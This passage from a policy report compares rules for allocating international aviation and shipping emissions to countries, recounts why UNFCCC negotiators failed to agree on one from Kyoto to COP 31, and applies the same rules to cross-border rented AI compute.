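| Austria | 1.14 | 1.55 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.48 | 3.01 | 2.00 |
| Canada | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 2.11 |
| Japan | 1.14 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 3.29 | 0.23 |
| Luxembourg | 1.14 | 3.68 | 0.57 | 3.32 | 4.58 | 1.14 | 0.37 |
| Netherlands | 1.14 | 3.13 | 4.39 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 1.96 | 0.55 |
| Switzerland | 1.14 | 7.80 | 10.01 | 7.85 | 7.89 | 5.84 | 2.77 |
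| United States | 1.14 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| World | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.52 |

Australia's allocation ranges from 1.14% to 2.86% and Austria's from 1.14% to 3.01%. The choice of option matters far more to Switzerland, whose allocation ranges from 0.5 to 4.5 Mt, while no option would add more than 1.26% for the United States.

Options 3 and 5 give almost the same results, differing by no more than 0.01 percentage points in 17 of the 23 countries. The match is so close that the model may have assumed that aircraft refuel wherever they take off, in which case the results are weak evidence about real fuel sales. Option 6 is within 10% of option 5 in 17 countries, but it would cut Australia's allocation by almost a third and raise Luxembourg's by more than a third. It would also raise the allocation for the Netherlands, which has a large transfer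 airport, so the model may not have captured transfers well.

Option 4 makes a bigger difference. Luxembourg would count less than a sixth of the emissions it would count under option 3, and the Netherlands, home of KLM, would count about 40% more. The 23 countries together would count about 64% of the world's emissions under option 3 and 71% under option 4.

Their share rises to 83% under option 7, but that figure and Austria's 3.01% are weak estimates because the model used GDP instead of travel data. Under options 2 to 6, Austria's allocation never exceeds 1.55%.

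Option 8, which leaves out emissions over international waters, would allocate only 0.52 of the 1.14 percentage points. Austria and Canada would still count more emissions than under option 5, probably because aircraft fly over them without landing.

The model's world total is about 242 Mt, far below the UNFCCC secretariat's 435 Mt for 1990, so its results are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting any country's tonnage.

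### Shipping in 2007 and 2015

For ships, the choice of rule matters much more. Position signals from about 44,000 ships, combined with a register of the companies behind them, give the following allocations for 2015. The fuel-sale column comes from International Energy Agency statistics. Here the operator is the company that decides how to employ a ship, and the manager is the firm that runs it from day to day. Each column lists the ten largest allocations in Mt of CO2, out of a total of about 660:

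| Fuel sale | Flag | Owner | Operator | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore 141 | Panama 119 | Japan 84 | Japan 68 | Greece 81 |
| China 57 | Liberia 74 | Greece 79 | Greece 60 | Germany 67 |
| United States 54 | China 61 | Germany 67 | China 55 | Japan 65 |
| UAE 49 | Marshall Islands 57 | China 63 | United States 50 | China 59 |
| Netherlands 45 | Singapore 47 | United States 51 | Germany 48 | Singapore 53 |
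| Russia 42 | Malta 36 | UK 40 | Singapore 39 | United States 38 |
| South Korea 30 | Bahamas 35 | Singapore 25 | Denmark 39 | UK 33 |
| Spain 24 | UK 34 | South Korea 25 | South Korea 35 | South Korea 29 |
| UK 20 | Greece 18 | Denmark 22 | UK 32 | Denmark 25 |
| Belgium 19 | Denmark 13 | Norway 19 | Switzerland 27 | Norway 22 |

Under each rule, ten countries would account for roughly 70% to 75% of the emissions, but only China, Singapore and the UK are among the ten in all five columns. The last three columns are similar because about three-quarters of the ships have their owner, operator and manager in the same country.

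For some small countries, the allocated emissions would far exceed the rest of the national total. Under the flag rule, the Marshall Islands' total would become more than 500 times as large, Liberia's about 82 times and Panama's 13 times. Allocating by fuel sales would more than triple Singapore's total and nearly quadruple Malta's, and the owner rule would double Greece's. China's and the United States' totals would rise by only about 1% under any of the five rules, even though both countries would receive some of the largest allocations under most of them.

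Heitmann and Khalilian (2010), in *Accounting for CO2 Emissions from International Shipping*, asked how much of the burden would fall on countries that had promised to cut emissions. They used 2007 data but had no record of ships' movements, so they multiplied the average fuel use of each type and size of ship by the number of such ships each country had. This method assumes that similar ships were equally busy.

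Countries with Kyoto targets would have counted 58% of the emissions under the owner rule, 55% under the operator rule, 32% under fuel sales, 29% under option 2 and 22% under the flag rule. Heitmann and Khalilian then added the countries that made pledges after the 2009 Copenhagen summit, including China, India and the United States. This raised the share to only 36% under the flag rule, but to between 78% and 84% under all the others. As more countries take on targets, the share of emissions covered becomes a weaker reason for preferring one rule to another. Almost every country makes a pledge under the Paris Agreement, so it matters more whether the country that counts the emissions can reduce them.

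To judge fairness, Heitmann and Khalilian compared the countries with the largest allocations to the countries that trade the most. No rule matched the two groups well. Option 2 came closest, but it would burden large economies regardless of how much they used ships. They chose the operator rule, partly because they thought it fitted trade better than the owner rule, though the difference is small. Six of the ten largest exporters are among the top ten under the operator rule, compared with five under the owner rule. Five of the ten largest importers are among the top ten under each rule.

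Their better argument is that operators choose a ship's speed and route and can pass the costs on to their clients. A comparable argument applies to owners, who choose the hull and engine of a ship that may sail for 25 years.

### The cost of leaving bunker fuel out

These comparisons all assume that the emissions are allocated, but a government also has to compare its allocation with the additional emission cuts needed if none are allocated. Den Elzen, Olivier and Berk (2007) estimated those cuts in *An analysis of options for including international aviation and marine emissions*. They projected that bunker emissions would grow from 0.8 billion tonnes in 2000 to 2.9 billion in 2050, while the world's total emissions would have to fall to stabilise greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 450 parts per million of CO2. Bunker fuel's share of the permitted total would rise from about 2% to 11%.

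If nobody offset this growth, world emissions would exceed the permitted path by about 3% in 2020 and 10% in 2050. (One chapter gives 8% and 15%, but the lower figures fit the projected tonnages better.) If other sectors did offset it, the EU might have to cut its emissions by 90% from 1990 levels by 2050, instead of 75%. That estimate also counts aviation's non-CO2 warming effects, which more than double aviation's impact.

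When den Elzen and colleagues included bunker fuel in regional targets, it made little difference whether they allocated it mainly by nationality or by destination, except in Central America, the region that includes Panama. Its required cut by 2050 rose from about 80% of projected emissions to almost 100% when ships' emissions were allocated by flag. But the model divided the world into only 17 regions and combined the Netherlands with its neighbours, so the results don't show the Dutch problem. The nationality version also used departures as a stand-in for the nationality of aircraft, so it did not really test option 4.

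They concluded that including bunker fuel in national targets, with emissions trading, would be cheaper than regulating the two sectors separately. Efficiency measures and biofuels would only reduce the growth in the sectors' emissions between 2000 and 2050 from about 270% to 150%. With trading, airlines and shipping companies could pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere. This supports putting the emissions under a common cap more than it supports any particular allocation rule.

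### Control, data and avoidance

*Aviation and maritime transport in a post 2012 climate policy regime* (Faber, Boon and colleagues, 2006) matches each option with the policies a government could use to control its allocation. Under option 3, a government could tax fuel. Under option 4, it could subsidise research by its own airlines and shipping companies or set standards for them. Under options 5 and 6, it could set standards or charges for every ship or aircraft on the route, whatever its nationality.

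This last point was decisive for Faber and colleagues, who assumed that rich countries would have stricter targets than poor ones. Under option 4, companies from countries with strict targets could lose business to foreign rivals, so Faber and colleagues preferred option 5, with option 6 as a possible choice for cargo ships.

An earlier report, published by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency in 2004, also found that option 5 was the only feasible choice for aviation, though option 4 might work if every country took part. It found no feasible option for ships yet, because nobody could reliably measure each ship's emissions. According to the UNFCCC, ICAO was already estimating each airline's fuel use at about that time, while IMO had no similar system. Ships now report their fuel use, so that objection is much weaker.

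The 2004 report also defends option 4 against the objection that a country would have to count emissions from flights that never touch its territory. It points out that a steelworks' emissions count toward the country where it operates, even if it exports most of its steel. The comparison is imperfect, because the steelworks emits inside the country and the government can inspect it.

Companies can avoid the rules by refuelling elsewhere under option 3, by moving the company or registering its ships or aircraft in another country under option 4, and by adding a stop under option 5. To deal with added stops by aircraft, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency report suggests treating all legs with the same flight number as one journey. Under option 2, moving a ship or company doesn't help, as Heitmann and Khalilian point out, but cutting emissions hardly helps either.

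All the rules would work better if governments coordinated their policies. The choice between them therefore depends partly on which kind of avoidance governments are best able to stop. This also helps explain why researchers working from the same list could recommend both option 5 and the operator rule for ships.

### The worked example under every rule

The same comparison works for the 50 million international chip-hours in the worked example. Option 2 also requires national totals, assumed here to be domestic use of 30 million chip-hours in H, 250 million in O, 10 million in S, 150 million in T and 60 million in U. These add up to 500 million, so the 50 million would add 10% to each country's total.

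Option 6 has a form based on origin as well as destination. If the result of the computation is the cargo, it sets out from H, where the chips produce it. The allocations, in millions of chip-hours, are:

| Rule | H | O | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No allocation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. In proportion to national totals | 3 | 25 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| 3. Host country, as the country of sale | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
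| 4. Owner's headquarters | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Place of registration | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Operator's country | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Where the job is sent from | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 5. Where the job arrives | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Half to each | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 6. Where the result sets out | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Where the result ends up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 12 |
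| 6. Half to each | 25 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| 7. Tenant's country | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 8. National space | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With its 30 million domestic chip-hours, H's total could be anywhere from 30 to 80 million.

Thirteen of the fourteen rules allocate the chip-hours, but they produce only eight different results. Four of the rules assign everything to H, because the chips stay in one place. For compute, the main choice is between the host, the operator, the tenant and the end user.

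### The eight test questions applied to compute

The UNFCCC secretariat's questions need some translation. "All greenhouse gases" becomes all types of chip, and "both aviation and marine emissions" becomes both training and answering queries. For the four main rules, the answers are roughly these:

| Question | Host | Operator | Tenant | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the country control its allocation? | Yes, through the site and its power | Yes, through the company | Yes, through the company | Only by restricting the service |
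| Are precise data possible? | Yes | Yes, with reports from abroad | If resellers report their customers | Often not |
| Does the polluter pay? | Poor fit | Partly | Good fit | Good fit for queries |
| Who bears the heaviest burden? | Small countries with large data centres | Mostly the United States | Countries with large AI companies | Countries with many users |
| Is all international use covered? | Nearly all | Nearly all | All but hidden tenants | All but untraceable users |
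| Does it work for all chips? | Yes, with a conversion | Yes, with a conversion | Needs a record of who used which chip | Needs a record of each query |
| Does it suit training and queries? | Both | Both | Both | Queries only |
| Can governments project it? | Fairly well, from building plans | Less well, as owners can sell | Poorly, as tenants can move | Poorly |

The "polluter pays" principle is the hardest part to carry over to computing power, because a chip-hour isn't a pollutant. A tonne of CO2 does the same harm whoever emits it, but a chip-hour may be used to train a dangerous model or to forecast the weather. A government would have to decide what the account is for, such as planning the grid or tracking who can build powerful models, before it could say who the polluter is.

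The conversion between chips can change the result. Suppose half of the 10,000 chips were twice as fast as the others. The 80 million chip-hours would then equal 120 million on the slower chips. If 40 million of the 50 million chip-hours used by the tenant from T were on the fast chips, its share would be 90 million out of 120 million, or 75% instead of 62.5%. Applying the host rule requires only the data centre's total, while applying the tenant rule also requires data on who used the fast chips.

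Countries could also use one rule for training and another for queries, just as they could treat aircraft and ships differently. If training were assigned to the tenant's country and queries to the end user's, T would count 30 million chip-hours for training and 8 million for queries, and U would count 12 million. The result is the same as under the destination form of option 6, but nobody would have to decide where the finished model "went". However, companies would have to report the two kinds of work separately and might label one as the other.

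### Double counting and gaps

Every allocating row in the example adds up to 50 million, but only if all the countries use the same row. If H and T choose separately between the host and tenant rules, the international chip-hours in their national totals are:

| | T counts by host | T counts by tenant |
|---|---|---|
| H counts by host | 50 million, in H | 100 million, half in each |
| H counts by tenant | 0 | 50 million, in T |

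Double counting increases as more countries use different rules. If H counted by host, O by operator, T by tenant and U by end user, their combined totals would include 162 million chip-hours for 50 million actually used.

Double counting and gaps can also occur together. Suppose H uses the half-share form of option 5, T counts by end user and U counts by tenant. H would count 25 million chip-hours, T 38 million and U none, for a total of 63 million. H and T would both count 19 million of the 38 million chip-hours that serve T, and no country would count 6 million of the 12 million that serve U.

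The accounts could still be wrong even if the world total were correct. For example, a second data centre, in T, might rent 50 million chip-hours to a company from H. If H counts by host and T by tenant, both countries count the work in the first data centre and neither counts the work in the second. Their totals still add up to 100 million chip-hours, the actual amount of international use.

Under a cap, gaps are more likely than double counting, because each government would prefer a rule that assigns the work to another country. H would choose the tenant rule and T the host rule, so neither would be charged for the 50 million. The incentive would reverse if future quotas depended on past use, because each government would then want a high figure for the base year.

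Even when every country follows the same rule, poor data can leave some emissions uncounted. Heitmann and Khalilian give two world totals for shipping emissions in 2007, 610 Mt based on fuel sales and 870 Mt based on estimates of the fuel ships burned. If the higher figure was right and each country had counted only the emissions from its recorded fuel sales, no country would have counted the remaining 260 Mt. To find a similar gap in compute, governments would have to compare what each data centre reports supplying with what its tenants report using.

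## Why no option was agreed

National totals add up only if every country uses the same rule, and governments have failed to choose one since December 1996. They disagreed about which country should count the emissions, whether to allocate them at all, and whether the UNFCCC should act before or after ICAO and IMO.

### Kyoto, 1997

A year after SBSTA cut its list to five options, governments met in Kyoto to agree on binding emissions targets. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), an eyewitness history written for the UNFCCC secretariat, follows the bunker fuel clause through its drafts. The EU and New Zealand had proposed policies for both ships and aircraft, with a role for IMO and ICAO, and Switzerland had proposed something similar for aircraft. The EU and Switzerland wanted to allow for a tax, which New Zealand's proposal did not mention.

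By November 1997 the EU's preferred version of the draft included a tax on aviation fuel and limits on these emissions, to be pursued through the two agencies. Negotiators dropped the clause from a later draft, then restored it without the tax as part of a compromise. It became Article 2.2 of the protocol.

The other part of the compromise was in a separate decision on methods, which kept bunker emissions out of national totals, as before. At Switzerland's suggestion, the decision also urged SBSTA to "further elaborate on the inclusion of these emissions" in countries' overall inventories. ICAO and IMO thus became responsible for controlling the emissions, while SBSTA remained responsible for allocating them.

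On 2 December the secretariat showed delegates how the strength of the leading proposals would change if the targets covered more gases, forestry or international bunkers. The delegates then agreed on targets that left bunkers out, so adding bunker emissions later would have changed what each government had promised.

### Allocation first or control first

In 1999 SBSTA asked governments for their views. The UNFCCC's *International Transportation* (1999) reproduces replies from the EU and six countries, none of them developing.

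The EU wanted agreement on one option by 2005, in time to negotiate the targets that would follow the first Kyoto period. It was worried about growth in aviation. The protocol was supposed to cut industrialised countries' emissions by 5.2%, but the EU calculated that the growth in flying from 1992 to 2010 would cause as much warming as a 4.6% increase in those emissions. About half of this would come from international flights, which the targets didn't cover, so growth in those flights alone could cancel almost half of the promised cut.

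The EU thought it might take three to five years to set up data systems for options 4, 5 or 6, so the work had to start soon. But it was willing to consider leaving the emissions unallocated if ICAO and IMO made "demonstrable progress". Switzerland wanted to move faster and proposed that a decision be made at the sixth Conference of the Parties, in 2000.

Norway wanted future targets to include bunker fuel but thought it was too early to choose a rule. It gave the most detailed assessment of the options. It rejected option 4 because ships' ownership and registration could quickly move between countries, making national totals unpredictable. It also lacked reliable fuel data for its own fleet, much of which sailed under foreign flags. Option 3 had the best data, but ships could refuel in countries without targets. Norway tentatively preferred to split each journey's emissions between the countries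 at either end, and it thought this would be easier for ships and aircraft (option 5) than for passengers and cargo (option 6).

The United States argued that governments had already settled the matter in Kyoto by deciding to work through ICAO and IMO instead of allocating the emissions. It interpreted Switzerland's proposed sentence as a request for more accurate separate reporting. It said that discussing allocation before the agencies had proposed policies would be "putting the cart before the horse", but it was willing to reconsider the question for the second round of targets.

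Japan and Australia also didn't want to prejudge the agencies' work. Australia pointed out that different policies need different allocation rules, so governments should choose the policy first. New Zealand thought allocation was premature because national governments had "few, if any, policy tools" to influence these emissions.

Australia's argument had merit, since a fuel tax suits one allocation rule and a charge on routes suits another. The weakness of its approach was that ICAO and IMO had no deadline, whereas the negotiations on new targets did. The agencies were slow, so governments had to set the next targets without bunker fuel.

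Parties objected even to a technical comparison of the options. A report by the consultants Det Norske Veritas included a survey of 15 Annex I Parties, more than half of which picked option 3. Norway objected to the heading "Preferred options by Parties", because Parties had been asked which option best fitted each Party's data, not which they wanted as policy. The United States and Australia wanted the report's discussion of the options' merits deleted.

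### Divisions within the EU

In October 2001, EU environment ministers gave another reason for allocating aviation emissions. ICAO's Assembly had endorsed a trading system in which airlines could buy emission reductions from other sectors. The ministers concluded that this would be compatible with the Kyoto Protocol only if governments limited aviation emissions and agreed how to allocate them. The UK's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, cited by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, warned that reductions might otherwise be counted twice. For example, if an airline paid a German power station to emit a tonne less, both the airline and Germany could claim the reduction.

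But the EU had not decided which rule it wanted. Denmark, which held the EU presidency, surveyed the member states and the European Commission in December 2002, and six member states had replied by the time the Danish agency published its report. Finland, the Netherlands and the UK said they could not rank the options yet, and Denmark gave no ranking.

The Commission preferred fuel sales for aircraft and option 5 for ships. Spain considered only aviation and preferred to allocate emissions by the airline's nationality. Austria's first choice was to allocate emissions to airlines and shipping companies instead of countries and give each company a cap. Together, the caps would reflect the overall target for Annex I Parties.

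These were preliminary views, not official positions. But the EU was the main supporter of allocation, and about two years before its own deadline, the three respondents that ranked the options each had a different first choice for aviation. One of the Commission's criteria was that the rule should not encourage tankering, yet it ranked fuel sales first for aircraft, probably because it also wanted a rule that used existing data.

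Austria's proposal was the closest to what governments later did through CORSIA and the EU's emissions trading system, which place obligations on companies.

### From deadlock to Copenhagen

The EU's 2005 deadline passed without a decision. The UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuel used for international aviation and maritime transport* records that nine Parties spoke on the subject at SBSTA's session in November 2006. The chair consulted them on how to consider it, but reported three days later that they had not agreed. In December 2007, according to the UNFCCC, seven Parties spoke, and a week of consultations again ended without agreement.

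At this stage delegates could not agree even on how to discuss the options. The official records do not show which countries objected or why. The UNFCCC lists reports by ICAO or IMO to SBSTA in May 2005 and at nearly every session since December 2009, but none in between, so their regular reporting seems to have lapsed during the deadlock.

Governments discussed bunker fuel more in the three months ending with the Copenhagen summit in December 2009 than in the previous ten years, according to Transport & Environment's *Aviation and Shipping Emissions after Copenhagen*. By then they were arguing mainly about global targets for aviation and shipping and measures such as a levy, which could also raise money for developing countries. Allocating emissions to countries had become a minor topic.

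The EU wanted the Copenhagen summit to set targets of 10% below 2005 levels for aviation and 20% below for shipping. Several developing countries thought these cuts were too steep. Norway, the United States, Canada and Japan wanted ICAO and IMO to set any goals, although IMO had told SBSTA that it could accept targets set there.

Governments also disagreed about who should have to act. Under the UNFCCC's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", every country has a duty to address climate change, but rich countries are expected to do more. ICAO and IMO generally apply the same rules to all aircraft and ships. If IMO introduced a levy, a shipping company from India might be exempt under the UNFCCC principle but would pay the same as a Danish company under IMO's usual approach.

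China, India and Saudi Arabia had insisted at ICAO and IMO that talks on such measures could not advance until after Copenhagen. They had a reasonable case under the convention, because a uniform levy would impose costs on companies from countries without emissions targets. The case for equal treatment was more practical, since shipowners could have avoided a levy limited to Annex I by registering their ships in other countries.

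One possible compromise was to charge every ship and aircraft but give the revenue to developing countries. Many of the poorest countries, notably Malawi, were more open to global measures than China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Some small island states doubted whether they would ever receive the money.

The United States opposed any link between bunker fuel and climate finance. It also wanted the summit to avoid the subject, apparently because it feared that any agreement on bunkers would include different duties for developed and developing countries. As a result, it sided with China and India, which wanted to preserve those differences.

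None of the drafts was agreed by consensus. The summit's final agreement mentioned only "alternative sources of finance", which might include charges on bunker fuel. Transport & Environment campaigned for tougher action, so its account is more reliable on what was proposed than on governments' motives.

Each set of talks had also become a reason to delay the other. In 1999 the United States, Japan and Australia wanted SBSTA to wait for ICAO and IMO, and ten years later China, India and Saudi Arabia wanted ICAO and IMO to wait for the UNFCCC.

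### Paris and after

Drafts of the Paris Agreement included a clause on limiting bunker fuel emissions through ICAO and IMO. Negotiators removed it in the last week, in December 2015, and the agreement mentions neither aviation nor shipping. The clause would not have allocated the emissions to countries. Governments write their own pledges under the agreement, so each can include its share of bunker emissions without waiting for the others, much as the UK plans to do in its domestic carbon budgets.

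SBSTA still has allocation on its agenda but hardly discusses it. ATAG's *COP/30 Aviation Report* (2025), written by an airline industry group, describes the November 2025 session. The chair tried to postpone the item without discussion, but China asked for a meeting, which lasted 50 minutes. China asked the only questions about aviation, and the other speakers, including the EU, Saudi Arabia and Australia, focused on IMO's troubled talks the month before. Everyone then agreed to postpone the item.

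The outcome in June 2026 was the same. SBSTA concluded only that it had continued to consider the matter and would do so again at its next session (UNFCCC, 2026). That session ended in Antalya on 14 November. Kung (2026), in *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*, lists the main unresolved subjects, and bunker fuel isn't among them. Given the earlier sessions, this probably means that delegates quickly postponed it again, not that they chose an option after thirty years.

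A UNFCCC decision would now cover less bunker fuel than before. The United States is withdrawing from the convention, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026), and it has long been one of the largest sellers of the fuel.

### Which explanations fit the record

The most obvious explanation for the lack of agreement is that each option would have burdened some countries far more than others. The EU acknowledged in 1999 that including bunker emissions would considerably change the totals of at least some Annex I Parties. But this explanation is mostly inferred from studies such as CE Delft's, which show who would have lost under each rule but not what delegates were thinking.

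Unequal burdens do not explain who supported or opposed allocation. Switzerland pressed for an early decision although it would have been among the countries most burdened by aviation emissions, while the United States opposed one although its total would have risen only slightly. Shipping trends do not explain the positions either. The UNFCCC reports that emissions from marine fuel sold in the United States fell by about 59% between 1990 and 2002, while those from fuel sold in the EU rose by about 35%. Under option 3, with 1990 as the base year, counting this fuel would have made an American target easier to meet and the EU's harder.

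National interests may better explain why the supporters of allocation could not agree on a rule. Norway was one of the largest shipowning countries, so it had good reason to dislike allocation by the owner's nationality, apart from its concerns about data and stability. Spain preferred allocation by the airline's nationality, which would have suited it because many tourists reach Spain on foreign airlines, although the survey gives no reason for Spain's choice.

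The dispute over differentiated duties is well documented for Copenhagen, but it explains the earlier failure to allocate emissions less well. Developing countries had no targets under the Kyoto Protocol, so they could have added bunker fuel to their national totals without having to cut anything. Allocation was therefore compatible with lighter duties for developing countries. The conflict arose when governments turned to a global levy or target, which would have applied to companies from every country.

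Poor data made agreement harder in the 1990s. According to the UNFCCC, the United States noticed that Canada apparently defined international aviation fuel as fuel sold to foreign-registered aircraft, so fuel for an Air Canada flight to London would count as domestic. ICAO's secretariat pointed out that an estimate of 138 Mt of aviation fuel for 1990, which the consultants had treated as international, also included domestic flights. The UNFCCC secretariat's 1996 figure of 435 Mt of CO2 from international aviation corresponds to the same 138 Mt of fuel, so it was probably much too high.

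The data later improved. By 2004, 34 Annex I Parties were reporting emissions from international aviation and 25 from international shipping (some of the others are landlocked). Ships now report their fuel use, and researchers can track individual flights. Governments are no closer to an allocation rule, so missing data can explain some of the early delay but not the later deadlock.

New Zealand's argument about weak national control is also less convincing than it was. The EU now charges foreign ships for part of their voyages to its ports and requires airlines to refuel at its airports. But these rules work partly because companies don't want to lose the European market. A small country acting alone would have less leverage, so the argument is still reasonable for New Zealand.

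The existence of ICAO and IMO is one of the best-documented causes of delay, because three governments explicitly asked SBSTA to wait for the two bodies and presented this as a question of timing. But SBSTA did not return to choosing an allocation rule after ICAO adopted its offsetting scheme in 2016. The record does not show whether ICAO's action made allocation seem unnecessary or some governments had never wanted it.

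Consensus decision-making made it easy to block a decision. The 2006 and 2007 consultations failed because some Parties objected, even though others wanted to continue. Under the convention's draft rules of procedure, an unfinished item automatically goes on the next session's agenda, so governments can postpone it indefinitely without rejecting it. The problem extends well beyond bunker fuel. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that governments could not reach consensus in November 2026 on how the UNFCCC should make decisions.

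Majority voting might not have produced an agreement, however. IMO's members can vote, and they still haven't adopted a carbon price for shipping. Governments also adopted the Kyoto Protocol by consensus, even though it covered questions that mattered more to most of them than bunker fuel did.

Another cause is that governments didn't need an allocation rule, because they could set and meet national targets that left out bunker emissions. This is an inference about motives, since no government gave it as a reason for opposing allocation. But the effect on incentives is clear, because if negotiations failed, every country kept its existing total, and those with growing ports or airports avoided a harder target.

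### Which causes would return for compute

Leaving out international use would be a much bigger problem for an agreement that limited compute than it was for the climate agreements. Bunker fuel was a small part of world emissions, and countries could cut most of the rest without it. Nobody knows what share of the world's compute is rented across borders, but it could be large, and it would grow if only domestic use counted, because companies could avoid the limit by renting through foreign subsidiaries. Governments that wanted a working limit would therefore be under more pressure to agree on a rule than the climate negotiators were.

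The pressure over how to allocate compute would be weaker if countries only wanted statistics, or if they regulated companies directly, as the EU does with large training runs. In 1999 the United States distinguished between allocating emissions for reporting and allocating them for targets. Countries could do the same for compute. They could first have each data centre report its chip-hours to the host government, without settling which country's limit foreign tenants' use would count towards.

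The options would also burden countries unequally if applied to rented computing power, probably more so than with bunker fuels. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute. Suppose they agreed on national limits, and a Chinese company then rented American-owned chips in Malaysia. Allocation by host would assign the work to Malaysia, by operator to the United States, and by tenant to China. If both governments wanted to stay below their limits, the United States would prefer allocation by tenant, and China would prefer either of the others.

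The two governments could bargain over the rule directly, because they are only two and would not need consensus among almost 200 Parties. But they would still need Malaysia's help to find out who was using the chips, and Malaysia might refuse to count work done for a Chinese company on American hardware. An agreement with more members would cover more of the rented compute but give more governments the chance to block it.

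New Zealand's objection would be weak against the host rule, because H controls the data centre's site and power. U would have a stronger case against an end-user rule, because it has no authority over the data centre or the tenant. Norway's concern about ownership and registration would apply almost unchanged to compute, because chips can change owners without moving.

Tenants can move far more easily than data centres, but only to places with available chips. In the example, the chips in H are idle for 7.6 million chip-hours a year. If other data centres of the same size were equally busy, the tenant from T would need all the idle time of nearly seven of them to replace its 50 million chip-hours. It could replace them more easily by outbidding other customers or waiting for new data centres to open. A government that set a limit would therefore have some time before much of the work moved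 away. Business could leave a port sooner, because a ship can usually find fuel elsewhere on its next voyage.

Countries with few chips might ask for looser limits to help them catch up, as developing countries asked for lighter climate duties. No established principle requires every data centre to face the same rules, so negotiators would not start with the conflict between the UNFCCC and the transport agencies. Different limits would still create the practical problem behind that conflict. If Kenya had a looser limit than Germany and the agreement counted compute by host, German companies could rent chips in Kenya once Germany reached its limit. Counting by the tenant's headquarters would prevent this if someone checked subsidiaries and resellers.

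Missing data would again be an obstacle, mainly for rules based on tenants or end users, because companies may treat data about them as a commercial secret. ICAO's secretariat warned of a similar problem in 1999: airlines and others had supplied some of its fuel data in confidence and might have to agree before anyone else could use it.

Computing power has no long-standing agency like ICAO or IMO, so governments could not put off a decision by waiting for one to finish its work. If they failed to agree, they would also have no existing agency to turn to. When the UNFCCC talks stalled, ICAO could still build its offsetting scheme on existing airline codes, operating licences and national aviation authorities, and IMO could require efficiency improvements through a convention that most of the world's fleet already followed. For data centres, governments would have to create the reporting system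 and the inspectors first.
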